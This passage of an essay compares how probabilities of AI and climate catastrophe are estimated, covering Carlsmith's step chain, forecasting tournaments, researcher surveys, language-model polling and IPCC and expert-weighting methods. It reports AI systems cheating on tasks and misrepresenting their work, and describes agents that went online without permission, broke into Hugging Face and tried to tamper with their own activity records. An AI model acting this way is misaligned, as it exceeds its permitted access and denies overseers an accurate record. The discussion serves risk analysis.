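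Breaking one path into many steps can make its probability look too small, an error critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

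The trouble was mostly with the conditional probabilities. A candidate who has won the first four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his chance of winning the fifth should rise. That adjustment is hard to make in advance because it requires vividly imagining a surprise.

An invented example shows how much this can matter for AI. Suppose that controlling advanced AI is either hard or easy, with equal probability, and three safeguards must fail before a catastrophe. Each fails 90% of the time if control is hard and 10% of the time if it is easy. Looked at separately, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the right answer is

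$$0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 \approx 36.5\%$$

If the first safeguard fails, advanced AI is probably hard to control, so the other safeguards are more likely to fail too. The second then has an 82% chance of failing, and if it does, the third has an 89% chance. Ignoring this dependence would understate the chance that all three fail by a factor of three.

People also tend to avoid probabilities near 100%. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, while ten at 95% give 60%, but few people feel sure enough to write down 95% ten times. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a chain of ten steps. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly everything people can.) The steps require AI that can do almost all human work for less than $25 an hour, along with cheap robots, huge numbers of chips, and no derailment by war, regulation, pandemic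 or depression. Their probabilities range from 16% to 95%, and the product is 0.4%.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" acknowledges that a framework of ten multiplied probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". It argues that its own framework is fair because each step is general enough to cover different routes and each probability is adjusted for the earlier steps. For instance, it raises the risk of war in a world close to AGI, since a country falling behind might attack. Whether or not these adjustments are large enough, the paper's 0.4% estimate isn't a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe. The paper notes that an AI able to design a weapon against humanity would need to do so only once, so it wouldn't matter if the AI cost far more than $25 an hour.

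The reviews of Carlsmith's report provide some evidence of the effect. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but they gave 1% when they estimated the overall probability directly. This gap may have another source, because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products. Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44%, and his overall figure was 65%. Carlsmith tried merging his six steps into three and got almost the same answer, about 5%, but he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in six.

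The multiplication rule is still valid. In a forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied to critics that refusing to split a claim can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true. Soares would rather list what must go right for humanity to survive, but this approach has its own bias. If five things must go right and each has an 80% chance, survival has only a 33% chance, and doom looks likely. Forecasters can therefore reach optimistic or pessimistic conclusions from the same middling guesses, depending on which outcome they break into steps. Calculating the probability both ways is an easy check, and a large gap between the results means that some of the steps need more thought.

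### The paths a single chain leaves out

Leaving out other paths to catastrophe also makes the total too low. Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen without all six of his premises being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He also excludes cases in which AI empowers the wrong people or a system has harmful goals that don't lead it to seek power.

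*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) includes another route to takeover. Firms that keep slow human decision makers may lose out to firms that hand decisions to AI, so people could give up control voluntarily through a series of individually sensible choices. The paper leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, and says that the total risk must be greater than its analysis allows for.

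If the paths are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each one, as with the dangers in Ord's table. The probabilities here for misuse and gradual loss of control are invented.

| Paths counted | Chance of escaping them all | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's chain (5%) | 0.95 | 5% |
| Adding misuse (3%) | 0.95 × 0.97 | 7.9% |
| Adding gradual loss of control (2%) | 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 | 9.7% |

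Two modest additions nearly double the total. Including such paths matters even more for someone who thinks the main one is unlikely. Adding the 3% for misuse would raise Aschenbrenner's overall estimate sevenfold, from 0.5% to 3.5%, but would hardly change Soares's 77%. Lifland is one of the few reviewers who estimated both the probability of Carlsmith's chain (30%) and that of an existential catastrophe from AI by any route (35–40%).

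Adding up many paths to catastrophe can also mislead. Twenty far-fetched paths at 2% each come to 33%, but if the true chance of each is 0.1%, the total is only 2%. People find it hard to tell 2% from 0.1%, so a long list of vague dangers can inflate the estimated risk, just as a long chain of steps can shrink it.

Sienicki and Sienicki add a distinction that Carlsmith's chain only partly makes, between a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation and an existential outcome. If $C$ is the catastrophe, $E$ the existential outcome, and $Q$ the chance of avoiding $E$ once $C$ has happened, then

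$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1-Q) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

The first term covers disasters that people don't recover from. The second covers permanent losses that happen without a disaster, such as a gradual handover of power. Only someone who thinks the second term's probability is zero can leave it out. Carlsmith's chain mostly leaves it out, because he requires a trillion dollars of damage, which a peaceful handover would never cause.

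Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, so the ones here are invented to illustrate why the second term matters. Suppose a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe has an 8% chance, people would avoid a permanent loss after it nine times in ten, and a permanent loss without a catastrophe has a 2% chance. The existential risk is then 0.8% plus 2%, or 2.8%, and most of it comes from permanent loss without a catastrophe, which better emergency planning would not reduce.

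### What 2025 and 2026 have changed

Recent events bear mostly on the early steps of Carlsmith's chain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of AI in AI research. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The best systems now complete research tasks that take an expert hours or days, compared with seconds in 2023.

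This makes Carlsmith's 65% for timing look too low, particularly since his deadline is 2070. His 80% for incentives also looks too low. He had wondered whether planning might not be very useful, but companies now run large teams of AI agents and openly aim to automate their own research. Even if both steps were certain, the total would rise only to about 10% with his other figures unchanged. A much higher total would require higher figures for alignment, damage or takeover.

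The same news about timing should change some people's estimates much more than others'. Wallace reached 2% because he gave timing only a 10% chance. If he became certain that such systems would arrive and kept his other figures, his total would rise to 17%. An anonymous reviewer also reached 2%, but had already put timing at 90% and doubted the damage step instead, so certainty about timing would barely change that reviewer's total.

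The evidence on alignment is less clear. According to Chan and colleagues, current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and recent ones have become harder to oversee. Companies use them anyway because they are useful, which fits Carlsmith's idea of flawed systems that still look worth deploying. However, cheating on a task is very different from seeking power over people.

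The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 comes closer. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents hacking exercises to complete in isolation from one another. They set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

*Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this has been badly misread. In the paper's view, the agents have no intentions and can't "go rogue". They were reward hacking, which means completing a task in a way the designers didn't intend, and even a robot vacuum cleaner can do that. OpenAI had trained the models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks without enough supervision. The paper holds OpenAI fully responsible.

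They are probably right about the responsibility, but the danger doesn't depend on intentions. Carlsmith's chain requires only systems that plan and act in pursuit of objectives, and Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that malice isn't necessary. Because the agents were unsupervised, the incident is weaker evidence of how agents would behave under proper safeguards. But a leading company ran powerful agents without those safeguards, which makes the damage step more likely.

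The incident happened during a test and caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage, so it is better understood as one of Carlsmith's warning shots. Whether it raises or lowers the risk therefore depends partly on how companies and governments respond. The last two years have provided almost no direct evidence on the takeover and catastrophe steps, where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed most.

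### How fast AI research might speed up

Chan and colleagues ask whether AI could speed up its own development so much that years of progress happen in months or less, which they call an intelligence explosion. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The employees know the subject firsthand, but their companies also benefit when people think their products are powerful.

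The argument is about a loop. Better AI does more research, which produces better AI. Against this, ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The balance depends on a quantity $r$, the returns to research effort. If $A$ is the quality of AI software and AI does all the research, the model is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers help, $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and $c$ is a constant. Progress gets faster as AI improves if $r$ is above 1, and slows down if $r$ is below 1.

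Existing estimates of $r$ for three areas of AI research have central values between 1.2 and 1.9. With the averages behind those estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks.

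The estimates of $r$ are very uncertain, and in two of the three areas the 90% range extends below 1. The data come from years when computing power was also growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware, in which case the true $r$ is lower. The calculation also leaves out other obstacles. Experiments need computing power, and if that need grows in proportion to the largest AI systems, the limited data suggest that software alone couldn't cause an explosion. A single training run can also take three months or more.

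Chan and colleagues report that the length of task AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that rate, seven more doublings would extend it from one working day to 128, or roughly six months, by about mid-2028. They call such extrapolations "tentative" and don't predict full automation of AI research within a few years, but they think the possibility should be taken seriously.

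An intelligence explosion would affect the later steps in Carlsmith's argument as well as the timing. He thought recovery from a trillion-dollar disaster was more likely if AI improved slowly, because people would have time to react. Fast progress would shorten that time and raise the probability of takeover. Developers might also deploy systems before working out how to control them. The steps are therefore correlated, and anyone who raises the timing probability because of an explosion should also raise some of the later ones.

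### Does it matter that nobody knows the route to AGI?

Hattiangadi and colleagues, who include the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi and the AI researcher Julian Togelius, believe that the probability of an AI catastrophe should be "vanishingly slim". They wrote in reply to the warnings of autumn 2026, and chose Chan and colleagues as their main target, though they wrongly say that the paper predicts full automation of AI research by 2028. Their argument has four parts:

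1. A high p(doom) depends on the expectation that companies will soon build AGI.
2. Nobody can give a precise route to AGI. If anyone knew how to build it, they would have done so.
3. Companies are counting on AI to find the route by itself, and its ability to write code is not evidence that it can.
4. The expectation of AGI is therefore speculation, and any rational estimate of doom is tiny.

The last step is the weak point, because nobody knows exactly how to make something until it is invented, whether that is a few years away or never happens. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction almost immediately afterwards, and the first reactor ran nine years later. But alchemists spent centuries looking for a way to turn lead into gold and never found one.

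Bayes' rule shows how much it should matter that nobody can yet describe a route to AGI. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance of AGI within ten years. If AGI is that close, there might be an 80% chance that nobody could describe the route today. If it isn't, the chance might be 99%. Learning that nobody can describe the route then lowers the 50% to about 45%. To lower it close to zero, one would have to believe that an invention ten years away almost always has a known route, and the history of technology doesn't support that.

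Even committed sceptics don't draw this conclusion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 60% chance that the necessary algorithms would be invented by 2043, though they wrote in the same row of their table that "No one knows how to do it." Their overall probability was low because of costs, chips and the other steps.

Hattiangadi and colleagues also ask why machines should be able to build something more intelligent than people when people can't. But people can build things that outperform them, as programmers did when they wrote chess programs that beat every one of them. AI research suits this kind of progress because an AI system can try many changes and measure which ones work. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research. This is some evidence that the method will reach AGI, where Hattiangadi and colleagues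 say there is none. It doesn't prove it, however, and there may well be a missing idea that no amount of trial and error will supply.

Their first premise is doubtful too. Carlsmith's argument requires only systems that outperform people at some tasks that bring power, which need not be AGI. The superforecasters gave such systems an 80% chance by 2070, and AGI a 40% chance. Catastrophe through misuse requires even less capable AI. An argument against AGI in the next few years also has little bearing on an estimate that runs to 2070 or 2100.

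The objection works much better against very high estimates. A 50% chance of extinction by 2030 requires AGI, or something close to it, to arrive almost at once, and a possible missing idea is a good reason to doubt that. The objection could also justify a lower probability for timing. But if Carlsmith's later steps are unchanged, even a 10% chance for timing gives a total of 0.8%. Getting the total below 1 in 10,000 would require a timing probability of about 0.1%, and the fact that nobody knows how to build AGI isn't enough to justify a figure that low.

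In the same article, Hattiangadi and colleagues describe climate change as an existential risk and argue that the race to build AGI is making it worse. But nobody can describe in any detail how warming would permanently ruin humanity's future either, and Halstead's very low climate estimate relies partly on that gap. If a missing route makes the AI risk vanishingly small, it should do the same for the existential risk from climate change. They could reply that the physics of warming is well understood and the doubt is about collapse and recovery, whereas for AGI the doubt starts with whether it can be built. But the case for an existential risk is no stronger because the unknown step comes last.

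## How probabilities are drawn from experts, forecasters and the public

Nobody can measure the chance that people lose control of AI, or that the survivors of a climate disaster fail to rebuild, so analysts who want a number have to ask someone for an estimate. Getting numerical probabilities from people is called elicitation, and the choice of procedure can affect the estimates more than the choice of people. In one experiment, changing the format lowered the public's estimates of extinction risk by a factor of nearly a million.

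### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament from June to October 2022 to see whether experts and superforecasters would come to agree about risks to humanity if they had months to argue and could earn money by arguing well. Of the 169 participants, the institute's full report lists 89 as superforecasters and 80 as experts, while its series of forum posts, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts typically worked on these risks in universities, research laboratories or think tanks.

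Participants made their forecasts in four stages:

1. Everyone answered alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions online with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and then revised their answers.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and revised again.
4. Each merged team looked at another team's arguments, and its members gave their final forecasts.

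An ordinary forecasting tournament rewards accuracy. A common method is to charge each forecaster a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is $q$ but states $p$ can expect an average penalty of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

A forecaster's expected penalty is smallest when the probability they state is the one they believe, but this gives little incentive to be honest about rare events. A forecaster who believes a risk is 1% and states 0.1% raises their expected penalty by only 0.00008, where the maximum penalty is 1. For extinction by 2100, forecasters would also have to wait a long time for the result, and nobody would survive to collect a prize for predicting it correctly.

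*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) proposed getting round this by testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgements. The tournament's organisers therefore paid bonuses for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

Some evidence suggests that the second kind of reward works. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned forecasters to different incentives on questions that did have checkable answers. Those rewarded for predicting other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those scored against real events, and both groups were more accurate than people with neither incentive. One worry is that predicting a group's opinion is useful only if the group is roughly right. If everyone in the tournament shared a mistake about AI, the participants who best predicted the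 others would have earned bonuses for repeating it.

These were the median probabilities of a catastrophe by 2100. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The experts for AI and nuclear war are specialists in each subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
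| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The institute points out that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. But the experts' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war, so the two disagreements are nearly the same size as ratios.

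*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave a higher risk for AI also tended to give higher risks for pandemics and nuclear war. So a participant's AI estimate partly reflects something more general, perhaps a view of how fragile the world is or a habit in assigning small probabilities. This is a good reason to take the AI and climate estimates from the same people. If a worried group supplies the AI estimate and a calm group supplies the climate estimate, some of the difference between the estimates will come from the choice of groups. The tournament can't provide both estimates because it had no comparable climate question.

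### Why the tournament changed so few minds

Four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the tournament report, calls this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. People are more tempted to do the latter when their forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. In support, the article reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

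The pattern has a more charitable explanation, since people who expect AI to become dangerous only after it passes some level of ability could make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and frightening ones for 2100 without contradicting themselves. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to justify, although it is a mistake about people rather than about AI.

Several participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format, in which they debated in written threads with about a dozen people, mostly under anonymous usernames. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another thought calls would have worked better.

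Dropout was also high among experts, at 51%, compared with 19% among superforecasters, who were used to this sort of work. The experts were an unusual sample to begin with. About 42% of them, but only 9% of superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers and have long worried about AI. The experts' 3% estimate for extinction from AI may therefore be higher than a typical specialist's.

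In a follow-up in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to fix some of these problems. It recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and had them read, write and talk over video for eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they had seen politicians and the public start to pay attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics.

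The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so these medians do not estimate expert opinion. The exercise is more useful for showing what the two groups disagreed about. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. They also gave similar probabilities, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, such as halving the population or making most lives miserable. Much of the disagreement was about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, which the concerned group expected by 2045 and the sceptics by 2450.

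Using a horizon of 2100 instead of a thousand years thus widened the gap between the groups from a modest difference to a ratio of more than 150 to 1. The definition of catastrophe probably widened it too. It covered only human extinction or a period of at least a million years with fewer than a million people or less than $1 trillion of yearly output. It excluded a world in which AI rules over billions of comfortable people. One commenter, whose views were otherwise close to the concerned group's, thought extinction was perhaps one-fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of some kind.

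The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement. The best one they found was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between them.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey needs far less from each person and can reach many more people. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the organisation AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 of them took part in autumn 2023. Each person typed a number without debating it or seeing anyone else's answer, and the researchers reported the medians and means.

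Each respondent received one of three randomly assigned questions about the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a deadline for that outcome.

| Cause named in the question | Deadline | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
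| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the question in the top row ranged from 0% to 70%. A journalist could accurately report either the median of 5% or the mean of 16%, but neither shows how much the researchers disagreed.

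In the row about control, people asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher probabilities than people asked about extinction from AI advances in general. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so can't be more probable. No individual made this mistake, since different people answered the two questions. Naming a specific cause probably made extinction easier to imagine.

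One question, which almost everyone answered, told respondents to assume that AI would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad", with extinction as its example, was 9%, and the median was still 5%. This category is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, which got 16.2%, and the question took very powerful AI for granted, so the answers should have been higher. Perhaps people give a disaster a lower probability when they also have to leave room for good outcomes.

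Dates were even more sensitive to wording. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, though an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. Respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% chance for tasks 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. As Grace and colleagues say, such effects suggest that even the averages are not an accurate guide.

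Critics have also questioned who chooses to answer these surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part. He told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took the point of view of people who already believed in existential risk. If many sceptics also declined, the resulting probability estimates would be too high.

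AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, from October 2025, has a fairly strong reply to concerns about selection bias. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and the organisation paid participants, generally $50, to attract people with no special interest. Only 15% of those invited took part, but 95% of those who answered any questions finished, so the questions about extinction didn't drive many people away. The best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI also had a median of 5%. Worried researchers may well have been keener to take part, but the median doesn't depend on them.

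The survey's age is now a bigger problem than its sample. Its respondents answered before companies had AI agents that could work for hours unsupervised. In the *FAQ*, AI Impacts said that it had run another round in 2024 and had yet to publish it. The newer surveys mostly measure something else:

- Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers and concludes that they are not. According to AI Impacts, 4% of the people invited to that survey responded.
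- Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed with various statements. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% that such risks are overstated.
- Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey from the autumn of 2026 in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

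None of these results implies a particular probability, since a researcher could want a slowdown because of a 1% risk or a 50% risk. At least a fifth of Field's experts must have agreed both that the risks deserve concern and that people exaggerate them, which is a reasonable position. The London survey doesn't contradict the 5% median, since someone may give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else.

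Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, and suggests that explaining these ideas would help. But concern could instead lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents matters. Before an event at Harvard on the dangers of AI, the organisers asked the audience nearly the same question, but with ranges to choose from instead of a blank space. The mean was 50.5%, three times that of the AI researchers. People who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical of the public.

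### Percentages or odds

Karger and his colleagues ran the most troubling experiment on question format alongside the tournament, with college graduates from the general public. One group estimated the chance of extinction as a percentage. Another read examples of improbable events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave estimates in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were lower by nearly six orders of magnitude. A full six orders would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

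The experiment changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the odds or the examples caused the difference. Commenters on the tournament's announcement disagreed about the cause. One thought that percentages themselves mislead, because people see them in contexts like elections, where anything from 5% to 95% is normal, and see odds in contexts like lotteries. Another suspected the examples, and proposed separating the two effects by giving some people examples of tiny probabilities in percentages and others everyday examples in odds.

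An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A commenter replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If switching to odds lowered the superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and the experts' ten thousandfold, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000, nearly eliminating the well-known disagreement between the two groups.

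Nobody seems to have tested this on experts. In October 2025 AI Impacts wrote that, to its knowledge, researchers had observed the effect only once, and it gave two reasons to doubt that the effect explains the 5% median. Respondents who mean one in a million but feel obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1. And if 5% meant something tiny, the many answers of 10% or 50% would be hard to interpret. Both arguments are reasonable, but they assume that people start with a number in mind. Someone who starts with a feeling that extinction is possible but unlikely may pick whatever number seems to match that feeling in the format the survey uses.

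AI researchers and executives usually give probabilities as percentages, while the low estimates of existential risk from climate change, such as Halstead's 1 in 100,000, are given as odds. Part of the gap between the AI and climate estimates could come from this difference in format. Ord's estimates are less exposed to this problem because he gave both as odds in the same table.

### Asking language models

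In November 2026, Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, put the question from the top row of the researchers' survey to 241 language models from 33 developers. He asked each model for a probability, a 90% range, the most likely cause and a short explanation, and repeated every query five times. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. In 88% of answers, the most likely cause given was loss of control over AI.

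The models learned from much the same text, which probably included the researchers' survey and the articles about it, and developers then trained them to answer in acceptable ways. Their agreement is therefore not equivalent to the consensus that human experts lack. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

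A standard formula shows how little such a crowd can add. If $n$ answers have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$ between them, their mean is only as reliable as the mean of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. Nobody knows the correlation for these models. If it were 0.5, the 241 models would be worth two independent judges, and adding a thousand more would make almost no difference. Even this is generous, because the formula assumes that the errors average out to zero. If they all inherited the same bias from their training text, no amount of averaging would remove it.

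The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which are usually more capable. Kauk raises the possibility that more capable models assess AI's abilities more accurately. Their estimates might also just reflect more of what worried people write. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate, though it raised the top of the range. Kauk suggests that a better test would be to withhold published estimates from a model's training and see whether its answer stays the same.

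### The IPCC's scale of likelihood

Climate science has nothing like a poll on p(doom). The IPCC's authors start from published studies and follow written rules for turning them into words. For each finding, a team judges how good the evidence is and how well the studies agree, and combines the two into a level of confidence from very low to very high. If the evidence supports a probability, the authors add a term from a fixed scale. The main terms are these:

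| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Outside experts and governments then review the drafts, and governments approve the summary line by line. The result is a phrase with a defined meaning that a large group has agreed on, such as the "likely" range for climate sensitivity.

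The IPCC's confidence ratings are easy to mistake for probabilities. Its medium confidence that the Atlantic circulation will not collapse abruptly before 2100 describes the quality of the evidence and the agreement among studies, not a roughly 50% chance of collapse. Readers also misjudge the IPCC's likelihood terms. In studies published from 2009 onwards, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that people take "very likely" and "very unlikely" to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the error.

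The scale is also too coarse for the outcomes compared here. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0% to 1%, so it would apply equally to Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change, Halstead's of 1 in 100,000, and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI.

Where evidence is thin and experts disagree, IPCC authors are supposed to report low confidence and generally leave out the probability. The chance that warming destroys civilisation falls into this category, so the lack of an IPCC estimate doesn't mean the chance is small. The chance that AI causes extinction would fall into the same category, so AI researchers who followed the IPCC's rules would publish no p(doom). The 5% median exists only because AI Impacts asked for a number regardless of how weak the evidence was. A comparison between the two fields therefore partly reflects how willing each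 is to publish a guess.

### Weighting experts by their performance

The IPCC's method works poorly for ice sheets, where models disagree and the most dangerous processes are hard to simulate, so some researchers use structured expert judgement, which tests the experts before relying on them. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the usual version for risks such as nuclear accidents.

1. The organisers write test questions in the experts' own field, to which they know the answers and the experts don't.
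2. For each test question and each real one, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance.
3. The organisers score the experts on the test questions, giving credit for ranges that contain the truth as often as they should and for ranges that are narrow.
4. They combine the answers to the real questions, giving more weight to experts with better scores. Experts with very poor scores get no weight.

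The three values divide the possibilities into four bands, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If $p_i$ are these expected shares, and $s_i$ the shares an expert achieves over $N$ test questions, the score for calibration is

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \geq 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2_3$ is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, and $C$ is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck. With 20 questions, an expert whose four bands contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values gets a perfect score of 1. An overconfident expert whose bands contain 5 each has missed with half of her 90% ranges and scores about 0.00014. Even if her ranges were twice as informative as the first expert's, she would have almost no influence on the result.

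In 2019 Jonathan Bamber of the University of Bristol, Cooke and other colleagues published the results of such an exercise. In it, 22 ice-sheet experts estimated how much melting ice would add to sea level by 2100.

| Warming by 2100 | Median rise from ice sheets | Rise with a 5% chance of being exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Including the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of glaciers, the total sea-level rise in the hotter case had a 5% chance of exceeding two metres. The IPCC drew on this work for the high end of its own projections. It had low confidence in those projections, but said it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high.

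Weighting experts by their performance on test questions has a weakness that also applies to AI forecasting. The test questions have to be about things already measured, while the real questions are about ice sheets in a climate that nobody has observed. An expert who is well calibrated about recent melting may not be well calibrated about a collapse in 2100. The test does at least identify people who are overconfident about their own subject before their forecasts are used.

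The AI estimates, by contrast, were not weighted by track record. The medians from the tournament and the researchers' survey count every participant equally, however accurate their past forecasts. The superforecasters earned their title by forecasting accurately, but mostly on politics and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to check the tournament's short-run answers, but the 2022 medians predate those checks.

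Researchers could improve estimates of catastrophe by weighting each person's estimate by how well he or she did on test questions that resolve within months. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public in spring 2026 when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The institute also asked a question that could serve as a test, which was how long a task AI would be able to do at that success rate by the end of 2026. The medians for all three groups were between three and four hours.

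However, test questions about AI would be much further removed from the real question than test questions about ice are. Knowing how fast AI improves at programming is little help in judging whether people could regain control of it after a disaster, which is where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed. Climate researchers have the same problem when they move from physical changes to the effects on people. Bamber's experts estimated sea-level rise in centimetres, and their scores on ice don't show how well they could predict how many people a flooded coast would kill or whether a ruined society would recover.

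## How much trust the two kinds of number deserve

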